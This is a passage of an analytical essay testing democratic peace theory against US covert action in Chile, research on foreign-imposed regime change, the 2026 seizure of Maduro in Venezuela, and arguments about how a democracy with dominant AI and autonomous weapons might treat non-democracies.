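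Devine is more convincing about the CIA's importance. By 1973 the Chilean economy was out of control, protests had become routine, and junior officers had already attempted a coup. American officials concluded in October 1972 that the Chilean military would not need their help to take power. Lockhart (2019), in *How Effective Are Covert Operations?*, also judged that the CIA's operations in Chilean elections were modestly effective at most. The CIA did claim in a memorandum that the newspaper money played a significant part in preparing the coup, but it was asking for more of that money and had a reason to exaggerate. Nobody can say with confidence whether Allende would have survived without American interference. But for theories about why democracies use force, the Nixon government's intentions matter more than whether it succeeded.

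### Which explanations the case contradicts

*Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* sets out the usual replies from defenders of the democratic peace. They argue that the targets of covert action were not stable, long-standing democracies, that these operations killed too few people to count as wars, and that secrecy kept liberal norms and institutions from working.

The reply about stability fails for Chile. Chileans voted a different political camp into the presidency in 1958, 1964 and 1970, and each time the losing camp handed over power. The reply about deaths is correct, and it defends the claim that democracies rarely fight wars with each other, but not the explanations of that claim. If democracies avoid war because they respect each other's right to self-government, they should not be willing to destroy that self-government by means short of war.

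Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, tested each of three explanations against the Chilean documents. They found the case highly inconsistent with the explanation based on norms, because Kissinger knew that Allende had won legally and still wanted him removed. They also found it highly inconsistent with the explanation based on checks and balances, because Congress and the press did not know about Track II and so could not force a public debate about it.

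Defenders of democratic peace theory could say that checks and balances failed in Chile only because Nixon evaded them, and that they still work when a government uses force openly. This defense is reasonable, but it limits the theory to force that leaders cannot hide. A weak democracy would then have little protection from a strong one with a capable secret service.

Downes and Lilley found the case more consistent with selectorate theory, which does not depend on respect between democracies. Under this theory, elected leaders should avoid policies that are likely to fail in public, but they noted that American leaders approved operations that were unlikely to succeed and that newspapers would probably expose if they failed.

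### Did officials expect Chilean democracy to collapse?

In *Stasis or Decay?* (2013), Michael Poznansky tried to reconcile the case with a version of the theory based on perceptions. He argued that democracies judge each other by where they seem to be heading as well as by how they are governed now. The usual restraints hold only if officials expect the other democracy to last. If they expect "democratic decay", Poznansky's term for its breakdown, covert force becomes possible.

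Some evidence fits this well. In September 1970, Kissinger told journalists that he had yet to meet anyone who firmly believed Chile would hold another free election if Allende won. The CIA had helped Frei defeat Allende in 1964, and Washington did not try to overthrow Frei, whom it expected to keep Chile democratic.

Tarak Barkawi, who had earlier criticized how researchers define war and democracy, rejected Poznansky's argument. According to Duck of Minerva, a political science blog that introduced their exchange, Barkawi thought Poznansky was giving the theory a "get out of jail free" card. American officials did see Allende as a threat, but in Barkawi's view they used words like "democracy" to mean governments that fitted the US-led order, so a researcher who adopts their forecasts also adopts that ideology. Kustermans (2018), in *Democratic Peace as a Historical Phenomenon*, reports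 Barkawi's conclusion that under better definitions of war and democracy, American covert operations would count as refuting the democratic peace.

Barkawi's complaint is not quite fair. Poznansky has to report what officials believed in order to explain what they did, and reporting a belief does not endorse it. The harder question is whether the forecast caused the intervention or only justified it. By Owen's test, officials should not change their view of a democracy unless its institutions change. Nixon ordered a coup seven weeks before Allende took office, when Chile's institutions were the same as under Frei. The forecast therefore rested on Allende's ideology and his Communist allies.

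Officials also had a chance to correct the forecast in March 1973, when Chile held a competitive congressional election and Allende's opponents won a majority of the vote. The CIA continued its operations, and in a memorandum that May it reported stepping up its work on the Chilean military so that key commanders might help those planning a coup. Kissinger's worry about Italy is also hard to reconcile with Poznansky's theory, because Allende would have set a more attractive example if Chile had remained a democracy.

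Officials could still have sincerely believed that Allende would end democracy while also wanting him gone for other reasons. To separate these motives, researchers would need cases in which officials expected a left-wing government to stay democratic or a friendly one to become a dictatorship. If Washington attacked the left-wing governments and left the friendly ones alone, its forecasts about democracy would not have been the main cause. Events after the 1973 coup tend to support that conclusion. Pinochet's government closed the Chilean Congress and executed about 1,200 people in three months, and the CIA kept funding *El Mercurio*, which was presenting the new regime favorably.

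### Would voters object if they knew?

Another defense of the democratic peace treats secrecy as evidence for it. *Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace* argues, partly on the basis of laboratory experiments, that democratic leaders who want to use force against another democracy do so covertly because their own citizens would see an open attack as illegitimate. The researchers also listed people whom the CIA had secretly detained after 2001. They found that people from democracies were much more likely than others to become targets of this secret coercion, as Good Authority's *Why do democratic governments so often engage in violent covert actions?* explains.

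Carnegie and colleagues tested this defense's assumption about voters in a survey experiment. People were more favorable toward covert intervention against democracies than the defense assumes. Respondents who cared most about open government disliked the secrecy but still weighed it against what they thought the operation would achieve. Carnegie and colleagues suggest that leaders may choose covert action partly because they expect the public to accept it if it is revealed.

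Both sets of results can be right. Voters may oppose openly bombing a democracy, as Tomz and Weeks's experiments indicate, and still tolerate a secret operation they hear about later. If so, hiding an operation does not show that voters would have punished it.

Leaders have other reasons for secrecy. Nixon told his aides to keep a "very cool and very correct" public attitude toward Chile so that Allende could not rally Chileans against American interference. In the early Cold War, the United States also ran covert operations in communist Albania and Soviet Ukraine, where no norm against attacking democracies applied. Secret operations can be cheaper than invasions, and they carry less risk of war with another great power.

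Carnegie and colleagues' finding may also help with the puzzle that Downes and Lilley left open. Let q be the chance that a covert operation succeeds, B what success is worth to the leader, r the chance of exposure and E the political penalty for it. Ignoring the cost of the operation itself, the leader gains from trying if

qB − rE > 0.

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. According to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), 39 percent of the covert attempts replaced the foreign leader. If the chance of success (q) is 39 percent, the benefit of success (B) is 10 and the chance of exposure is 80 percent, an operation is worth 3.9 − 6.4 = −2.5 to a leader who would lose 8 if it were exposed, and a cautious leader would refuse. If voters barely mind and the leader would lose only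 2, the operation is worth 3.9 − 1.6 = 2.3, so a leader can expect to gain from an operation that will probably fail and probably become public.

The reaction to Chile was somewhere in between. Nixon had already resigned over Watergate when the press exposed the CIA's campaign in September 1974. His successor, Gerald Ford, publicly defended the operation, but Congress passed a law requiring presidents to report covert operations to several of its committees. A Senate investigation followed. These reforms made it harder for a president to act alone, but they came too late to help Chile.

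O'Rourke's data also show that the United States was most likely to succeed at regime change when its target was weak, democratic and an American ally. A country with a free press, legal opposition parties and friendly ties to the United States gives foreign agents many people to approach. The openness that is supposed to reassure other democracies can therefore make a weak democracy easier to overthrow.

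### Does regime change spread democracy?

Governments often say they are removing a foreign ruler to free that ruler's people. If these interventions usually led to democracy, weaker non-democracies might suffer in the short run but gain lasting protection, since they would join the group of states that rarely fight each other.

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) examined 70 cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. They counted a case if one government removed the effective leader of another state by force or coercion and that state remained formally independent afterwards, which excludes annexations and colonial conquests. They included Chile in 1973, although people still dispute how far the United States caused that coup, as Kornbluh and Devine's exchange shows.

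Comparing these countries with all others would be misleading, because interveners do not choose their targets at random. Suppose that 5 percent of poor, divided countries and 40 percent of rich, united ones become democratic within ten years, and that intervention makes no difference. If nine in ten interventions target poor, divided countries, about 8.5 percent of the targets will become democratic. If the remaining countries are split evenly between the two groups, 22.5 percent of them will become democratic, so intervention would look harmful even though it had no effect.

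Monten and Downes matched each country that experienced regime change with similar countries that did not, using characteristics that affect a country's chances of democracy. On average, regime change brought little democratic gain, and its targets were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. In a Belfer Center policy brief on the research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, they add that democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and that the United States did no better than other democracies.

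The average hides large differences between kinds of intervention.

| What the intervener did | Examples | What usually followed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the leader but left the regime's institutions alone | Iran 1953, Chile 1973 | Democracy least likely |
| Set up new democratic institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections | West Germany and Japan after 1945 | Democracy, but mainly in countries with favorable conditions |
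| Restored an earlier democracy | France, Belgium and the Netherlands, 1944–45 | Democracy resumed, but outsiders had not created it |

The favorable conditions were a developed economy, a population without deep ethnic or social divisions, and earlier experience of representative government. This makes it harder to spread democracy by force, because strong states can most easily overthrow the governments of poor and weak countries, which usually lack these conditions.

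The effect of the intervener's own efforts is less certain. In *Article Review 26* (2014), a generally favorable review, the political scientist Mark Peceny points out that efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive effect in the model that used all 6,618 observations. In the matched comparisons, the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. Peceny agrees that the matched results deserve more weight. But he thinks the definition leaves out some successes, such as El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pressed an ally to hold elections without removing its leader. It also leaves out failures, such as the American-backed rebellion in Angola, so a broader list might not change the overall results.

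William Nomikos also objected to how Monten and Downes had sorted their cases, and they debated the issue in *Correspondence* (Nomikos, Downes and Monten, 2013). Nomikos reclassified some of the cases as "foreign-imposed democratization" and estimated the effect of those interventions separately. The distinction makes sense, because cases in which the intervener never tried to create a democracy are not evidence that trying is useless. Sorting cases this way is risky, however, because researchers already know how each one ended. Suppose 6 of 20 serious attempts succeed, a rate of 30 percent. If a researcher decides that five of the failures were never serious, the rate rises to 40 percent, although the outcomes are the same. Monten and Downes's data also limit the objection, because even interveners who sponsored elections had little success in countries where conditions were unfavorable.

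Regime change can also leave a country more violent. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes studied two centuries of cases and found that forcing out a government made civil war, violent changes of leader and wars with other states more likely in the following years (reported in Responsible Statecraft, *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash*, 2021). Downes traces much of this to the new leader having to satisfy both the foreign sponsor and the local population. If they want different things, pleasing one angers the other. An invasion can also scatter the old army, leaving thousands of armed men with no reason to support the new government.

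### Why elected leaders may prefer a dictator

Interveners may also fail to spread democracy because they do not want to. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, argue that researchers should look at which of the target state's policies matter most to the intervening leader's political survival. Voters at home reward that leader for results such as cheaper oil, a military base or a vote against a rival, but rarely for good government in another country.

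The selectorate model implies that a dictator can deliver the policies an intervener wants more cheaply than an elected leader can. Suppose a foreign policy that the intervener wants would cost each citizen of the target country the equivalent of $100. A dictator who depends on 1,000 supporters could compensate them all for $100,000. An elected president who depends on two million voters would need $200 million, or would lose office to an opponent who promised to reverse the policy. An intervener who pays the compensation will usually prefer the dictator, unless the country's voters already want the policy.

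Pinochet's Chile fits this argument, as does Iran after the 1953 coup, in which the United States and Britain helped the shah take power from an elected prime minister. But Peceny notes that several democracies have made real efforts to build democratic institutions after intervening, which a simple preference for dictators cannot explain. Installed governments are also less compliant than the argument suggests. O'Rourke found that those installed through American operations were no more likely than others to vote with the United States at the United Nations or to trade more with it, and no less likely to get into a militarized dispute with it over the next ten years. Governments that survived failed attempts became more hostile.

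Elected leaders might therefore prefer dictators but find them disappointing in practice. One explanation is the new ruler's divided loyalties, which Downes blames for later violence. A ruler who follows foreign orders too closely may soon face a revolt.

### West Germany and Japan

People who favor regime change often cite West Germany and Japan, which became stable democracies and American allies after 1945. Both met Monten and Downes's conditions. They had industrial economies, skilled workforces and relatively little ethnic division. Germany had been a democracy from 1919 to 1933, and Japan had had party governments and voting for all adult men in the 1920s. The Allies had also defeated both countries completely, so no rival army remained to fight the occupation.

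East Germany shows that these conditions were not enough and that the outcome also depended on what the occupier wanted. It had the same history and much the same economy and society as the western zones, but the Soviet Union occupied it and set up a communist dictatorship that lasted until 1989.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's argument can explain why the United States wanted democracy in West Germany and Japan. Many people in both countries feared the Soviet Union and needed American trade and protection, so governments that answered to them were likely to choose policies the United States could accept. The United States could therefore support democracy and still have reliable allies there, whereas Nixon thought he had to choose between the two in Chile.

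That makes both countries poor guides to most later interventions. The United States also planned for democracy in Iraq and sponsored elections there, but the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003 set off a violent conflict between Sunni and Shia Muslims. Nearly ten years later, Downes and Monten's brief described Iraq as barely more democratic than before the invasion, based on ratings from the research organization Freedom House.

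### Venezuela since January 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces struck targets around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Unlike Denmark and Colombia, which President Trump threatened the same month, Venezuela was not a democracy. Maduro had stayed in power after the 2024 election, which he lost heavily according to tally sheets the opposition collected from polling stations. The attack is therefore consistent with the democratic peace, and it is a recent test of what restrains a democracy when its target is a weak autocracy and of what the target's people get afterwards.

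Congress did little to restrain this attack. It had not authorized the operation, and the administration did not consult it beforehand. A few days later, five Republican senators joined the Democrats to advance a resolution that would have barred further military action without congressional approval. Two of the five then changed sides, and the Senate blocked the resolution 51 to 50. Nixon had avoided Congress in 1970 by keeping his plans secret. Trump showed that a president can also avoid it by acting quickly and openly, as long as enough members of his party support him afterwards.

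The institutional account can explain why the raid was so easy politically. It was over within hours and killed no Americans, so most voters sacrificed almost nothing for it. Critics in Congress were arguing against an operation that had already succeeded.

Maduro's government survived his removal. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and most other officials kept their posts. Trump passed over María Corina Machado, the opposition's most popular leader, saying she lacked the support to govern. He warned Rodríguez that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate, and demanded access to Venezuelan oil for American companies. Within weeks, Venezuela changed its oil law to give private companies a larger role.

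The case fits Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's argument very closely. An elected leader removed a hostile dictator, kept the dictatorship, and obtained the policy he wanted from a ruler who depended on him. But a more charitable explanation is that he was being cautious. Rodríguez, unlike Machado, had the cooperation of the army and the civil service. The American decision to dissolve Iraq's army had helped start an insurgency, so a government could sensibly prefer to leave the existing state in place. Downes's findings about civil war support that caution. Once the country is stable, a government that was only being cautious should press for an election, while one that wanted a compliant ruler should be content to wait.

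By late 2026 Venezuela still had no election date. In September an opposition group was demanding a timetable and complaining of obstacles from both Trump and Rodríguez, Espinoza reported in *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado* (2026). The headline's term for the previous eight months, "gobierno tutelado" (government under tutelage), resembles Mill's justification for foreign rule over peoples he thought unready to govern themselves.

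On October 29 Rodríguez promised a vote under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date (Martinez 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). At the time, the opposition was demanding elections and Washington was promoting its own road map (CNN Chile 2026, *Elecciones en Venezuela*). In the speech (also covered in MercoPress 2026, *I am the right person*), she said that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state deeply could lead the transition. By mid-November she was not ruling out running herself. When *The New Yorker* asked about it, she said that she had never wished to take part in elections, and then that she did not know (Mann 2026, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*).

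Venezuela may still hold an election, even though ten months have passed without a date. Japan voted seven months after its surrender in 1945, but West Germany did not hold its first national election until 1949. Venezuela was also a democracy for about four decades from 1958, an advantage that most targets of regime change lack. But its economy has shrunk enormously since 2013, and the United States removed one man and left his institutions in place, the approach that Monten and Downes found least likely to lead to democracy. Even if Venezuelans vote, they may choose a president who wants to renegotiate the oil terms, and Washington would then have to decide whether to accept the result.

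## How would a democracy with dominant AI treat non-democracies?

The raid on Caracas took a few hours and killed no Americans. A democracy with a large enough lead in AI might be able to do the same to almost any government. An AI-dominant democracy is a democracy, or an alliance of democracies, whose lead in AI would let it overpower any other state. No country has such a lead yet, so evidence about how an AI-dominant democracy would behave has to come from how democracies have treated states they could already overpower, and from research on what happens to democracies' restraints when machines do the fighting.

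### The case for a democratic lead

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." It would consist of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than people. He wrote that if one state's armed forces controlled such a system and no other state had an equal, the result would resemble a war between humans and mice. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up.

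Amodei worries most that the Chinese Communist Party will be the first to have dominant AI. Dictators have always needed police and soldiers, and there are some orders people will refuse to carry out. An autocracy with AI surveillance and armed drones would not have that problem, so its people might never be able to overthrow it. He therefore wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips to China and to build the strongest AI themselves. They could then defend themselves against autocracies and also "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". He would also help democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which could mean anything from spying to the kind of operation the CIA ran in Chile.

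In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought tighter export controls could help extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expected such a lead to deter aggression, let democracies write the rules for AI, and help them get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It also hoped for peaceful relations with China and supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety.

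Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more military version of the argument in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be just as decisive. It might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

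These proposals protect a democracy's own citizens in much more detail than they protect foreigners. Amodei would forbid using AI for mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and suggests new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He also suggests that branches of government other than the executive help oversee any drone army, so that a handful of people cannot command it. For people abroad, he proposes an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. The taboo would apply to democracies too, but he does not explain who could enforce it against the strongest state. Anthropic says little about what should limit the terms a leading democracy could demand. Aschenbrenner offers foreign governments the most. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it promise not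 to interfere in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons.

Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That rule may do little to protect foreigners. Mill, for example, wanted free government in Britain but saw no contradiction in governing India without its people's consent.

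### Autocratic and aggressive are different things

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 reply to Amodei in Current Affairs, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, not whether it threatens others. It says the United States has a far worse recent record than China of attacking foreign countries. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own defense, a second sees this as preparation for an attack, and both end up less safe. It adds that his company would profit from the arms race he recommends.

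The record supports the distinction. Democracies start few crises with each other, but it is far from clear that they start fewer with non-democracies than autocracies do. The comparison with China is less convincing. China conquered Tibet and attacked Vietnam in 1979, and it has since shown restraint while facing a stronger rival, which is poor evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead. The criticism also doesn't refute Amodei's point about China's own citizens, because AI could make their government permanent whether or not it ever attacked anyone.

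Current Affairs calls for the United States to work with China and strengthen the United Nations. Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty between equals is fanciful, since each side would fear that the other was secretly racing ahead. But he acknowledges that the race is also dangerous, because a government that expects to be at a rival's mercy has a reason to attack first. Suppose it values its independence at 10 and sees a 20 percent chance of keeping it once the rival dominates. Waiting is then worth 2. If attacking the rival's datacenters would bring losses of 3 but raise the chance to 60 percent, attacking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3, so it attacks. If a promise of noninterference convinced it that its chance without attacking was 50 percent, waiting would be worth 5 and it would hold back. So the proposal to lead and then be generous works only if other governments believe beforehand that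 the leader will be generous.

### Dominance without a war

A country might also come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present, economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Davidson models this with the formula

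Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the speed. The larger economy now grows faster, so its share of the total keeps rising. The table shows what happens to two blocs that start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and do not trade or copy each other's technology.

| Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|
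| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc almost triples its output and still ends up with almost no power.

The leader would need more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it has more than half. The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which Davidson thinks would be very hard. American companies would want to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. He also notes that shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans' values, but this reluctance would not help an autocracy.

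Davidson calls the argument speculative, and most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. The argument matters here because such a takeover would involve no battle, threat or coup, so none of the datasets on war and peace would record it. The usual restraints on war would not apply either, since no voter would have to fight and no legislature would have to authorize force.

### Wars that voters would refuse to fight with soldiers

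Under the pB − C rule, machines could lead voters to accept wars against weak targets that they would otherwise refuse. A poor country might offer an attacker little, so that B, the value of winning, is only 3. If the chance of victory, p, is 90 percent and the losses, C, are 4, a war fought by soldiers is worth 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3, and voters refuse it. If machines cut the losses to 0.5, the same war is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.2, and voters accept it even though the poor country is no richer or more threatening than before.

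Machines also make voters willing to fight over smaller issues. With soldiers, B must be more than 4/0.9, or about 4.4, before voters accept a war. With machines, it need only be more than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.6. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, use the same rule to study threats. They mainly conclude that a strong state with autonomous weapons can make believable threats against a weak one, because it would lose little by carrying them out. The weapons would change much less between states that can still devastate each other. They add that strong states may start threatening weak ones over minor issues they used to ignore.

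Believable threats have often failed because weak governments feared that giving in would bring more demands. Sterbenz and Trager add that a very strong state loses little if talks break down, so its diplomats cannot show that they are serious by taking risks. The state has to rely on its reputation for following through, and protecting that reputation can draw it into wars it does not want.

Democracies seem to like weapons that keep their soldiers safe. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, found that 24 of the 34 countries with medium or heavy drones were democracies. They argue that drones suit elected governments because they seem cheap, they spare a country's own troops, and their precision seems to fit the laws of war. They expect these attractions to make democracies more willing to attack non-democracies. Their count only weakly supports this, because more than half of all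 countries were democracies at the time and democracies tend to be richer. Sauer and Schörnig also did not test whether countries with drones went to war more often.

Their example from Libya is better evidence, because it shows a government using the safety of its troops to avoid a legal restraint. The War Powers Act limits how long a president can keep fighting without Congress's approval. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue the air campaign without that approval, partly because there were no American ground troops and therefore little risk of American casualties. If that argument holds, a war fought entirely by machines might never need Congress's approval.

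*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation published by the research organization RAND, models two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. It also reports a survey in which robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence.

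This result counts against the simple version of the pB − C rule, in which voters support any war once their expected losses are low enough. It does not settle the question for democracies, because Russians live under an autocracy that punishes opposition to its wars, and some may have hidden their views. The dissertation dates from August 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine, when any question about intervention was unusually sensitive. Even if robots never make the public want a war, elected leaders might find it easier to start one if the public is indifferent to it.

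### Winning a battle and getting obedience

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) also expects governments to fight more often if machines replace soldiers, since they will need less political support to use force. But he doubts that machines will make wars decisive. A government that risks only machines reveals little about how much it cares about the outcome, so its opponent has reason to hold out. Unable to kill soldiers, the opponent may attack the stronger country's civilians instead. Gartzke compares this with Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans in 1993 led President Clinton to withdraw.

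Gartzke and Aschenbrenner draw different lessons from the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner focuses on the 100 hours in which the coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army, while Gartzke focuses on the earlier weeks of bombing, which did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait. Both accounts are right. Technology that can quickly destroy an army cannot so easily make a government or a people cooperate.

Powerful AI might close that gap. Resistance movements have worn down stronger countries by killing occupying soldiers and hiding among the population. Machines could replace the soldiers, and the surveillance that Amodei fears from autocracies could also find people hiding in an occupied city. Portugal's army overthrew its government in 1974 largely because officers were tired of fighting in Africa, and an occupying force of machines would have no such officers. Gartzke's argument therefore fits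 today's drones better than it fits the systems Amodei has in mind.

### The other restraints

AI could make war easier to afford through cheap weapons and economic growth. The maker of the Valkyrie, a jet-powered combat drone, has put its price at $2 million to $5 million, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024). If a country's output grew tenfold, a war that would take 5 percent of its annual output today would take half a percent. But rich countries gain less from seizing land, as Gartzke points out. If the value of victory fell below 0.6 in the example above, voters would refuse even the war with machines. They would still have reasons to use force over other matters, such as a foreign government's weapons or policies.

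Democracies' fear of defeat has protected strong non-democracies more than weak ones. Doyle thought Soviet nuclear weapons made American leaders cautious, whatever they believed about communism. If AI could find nuclear submarines or disable missiles, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner think it might, Russia and China would lose that protection. The relevant precedent would then be how democracies have treated weak states, rather than how the United States treated the Soviet Union.

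Allies matter less to a state that needs no foreign bases or troops. In 1956 the United States stopped Britain's attack on Egypt by threatening the pound, but nobody could do that to a country that dominated the world economy. For now, allies still have some leverage over AI. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are essential to the chip supply chain, and Davidson thinks a country that suddenly cut itself off from such suppliers would suffer a large but temporary fall in output. The allies' leverage helps a non-democracy only if they would use it on that country's behalf. French and German opposition did not stop the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

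Legislatures and courts seem to restrain leaders more than elections do, but machines could act before a legislature meets. Courts mostly protect people at home. Amodei names two American safeguards against turning the armed forces on the population: the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the army's role in law enforcement. But in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

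AI may also weaken publicity. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that with fewer people on the battlefield, it will be harder for journalists and civilian officials to learn what happened there and easier for governments to hide war crimes. Some operations might involve no battlefield. Amodei imagines one country taking over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which the target could respond. A president planning a covert intervention like the one in Chile would have to rely on fewer people to keep it secret.

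That leaves moral reluctance, which machines do not reduce in any obvious way. It can enter the voters' rule as an extra cost, M, so that they accept a war only if

pB − C − M > 0.

When soldiers fight, voters refuse to attack the poor country even if M is zero, but when machines fight, they refuse only if M is above 2.2. Americans seem to have moral objections to attacking peaceful and humane countries, but they were nearly as ready to strike an elected government that tortured people as they were to strike an autocracy. Supporters of a war can also make a moral case for it by saying that it will free people from a cruel ruler and that hardly anyone will die.

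### Could dominance make a democracy gentler?

Fear has caused many of the worst things democracies have done to weaker states. Mill wrote that Britain did not feel secure in India until it had destroyed its neighbors' military power. Kissinger worried that Allende's example would help communists in Italy, which mattered because of the Soviet Union. A state that nobody can threaten has less need to attack first or to keep friendly dictators in power. It could also more safely follow Cobden's advice to leave other countries alone.

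The years after the Soviet collapse are a partial test of this argument. The United States had no equal, and it supported fewer dictators against left-wing movements. But it still invaded Iraq in 2003, largely because of weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. American leaders feared Iraq, or said they did, even though their country was far stronger. Powerful AI could revive such fears about any country. Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea could use it to design biological weapons, and Amodei worries that undemocratic governments might seize large datacenters on their territory. Voters who would support bombing an autocracy close to building a nuclear weapon might also support bombing one close to building its own powerful AI.

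Machines could also make individual wars less deadly. Sauer and Schörnig note that NATO's pilots bombed Yugoslavia less accurately because they flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and that a drone can risk flying lower. Losing a machine also creates less pressure for revenge than losing a person. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

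Even if each war kills fewer people, total deaths could rise if wars become more common. For example, if machines halved the deaths per war but tripled the number of wars, ten wars that would have killed 10,000 people in total would become thirty that killed 15,000. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make this argument without numbers, and it holds even if autonomous weapons obey the laws of war perfectly. Nobody yet knows how many more wars there would be. Gartzke thinks some disputes would end without fighting because the weaker side would see it had no chance. That would save lives, but the weaker side would lose as much of its independence as if it had fought and lost.

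A dominant democracy could also protect weak autocracies from each other. The coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 rescued Kuwait, an undemocratic monarchy. The RAND dissertation suggests that better American weapons could deter rivals from attacking third countries if the weapons improve America's chances of winning or make it cheaper to mobilize. American dominance might be the safest arrangement available to a small autocracy next to a large one.

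### Toleration, containment and conversion

An AI-dominant democracy could follow three broad policies toward non-democracies.

| Policy | What the dominant democracy would do | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Toleration | Leave a government alone as long as it does not threaten others | Peaceful relations with undemocratic but unthreatening states |
| Containment | Stop it from expanding or acquiring the most powerful AI | American policy toward the Soviet Union |
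| Conversion | Press or force it to become a democracy | West Germany and Japan after 1945, Iraq after 2003 |

Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference is a form of toleration with conditions about weapons and safety. It is close to what Rawls proposed for decent peoples, except that Aschenbrenner does not require a government to respect human rights. Democracies have often lived peacefully with dictatorships, but less reliably when the dictatorship was weak and had something they wanted. Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs in 2003, and NATO democracies still helped overthrow him in 2011.

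AI also creates a new moral objection to tolerating non-democracies. Mill opposed intervention partly because he thought a people that wanted freedom would fight for it. If AI surveillance can detect every conspiracy, even a people willing to "brave labour and danger" could not win. Mill allowed free countries to help when foreign troops had upset the contest between a people and its rulers, and one could argue that an army of machines upsets it just as badly. This argument is serious, but the dominant democracy would decide when it applied, just as liberal empires had the power to decide who needed rescuing.

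Containment kept the United States out of a direct war with the Soviet Union, but people in other countries suffered for it. In the name of stopping communism, the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam and helped overthrow elected governments. With no equal rival to contain, a dominant democracy might have less reason to do such things. But Amodei's proposal goes further than containment. A democracy can contain an autocracy by watching its borders and controlling exports. To "limit" how an autocracy uses AI on its own citizens, the democracy would have to know what happens in that country's datacenters and police stations and be able to intervene. If the autocracy refused to comply, the democracy would have to give up or use force, and its policy would begin to turn into conversion.

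Amodei goes further, raising the idea that people may be unable to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He does not call for wars to end it. But a government that held this view about autocracy and could easily remove any dictator would have both a reason and the means to do so. Regime change has rarely produced democracy except in countries that were already rich, united and used to representative government.

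AI might improve those odds by making poor countries richer or by helping new governments run schools and courts. It could also make installing a compliant dictator more tempting. In the selectorate model, a dictator's cooperation is cheap to buy because he needs few supporters. If his foreign patron gave him an army of machines, he would need hardly any. Downes found that installed rulers often fall because they cannot please both the foreign power and their own people. A ruler protected by machines could ignore his people, so the arrangement might last much longer than Pinochet's did.

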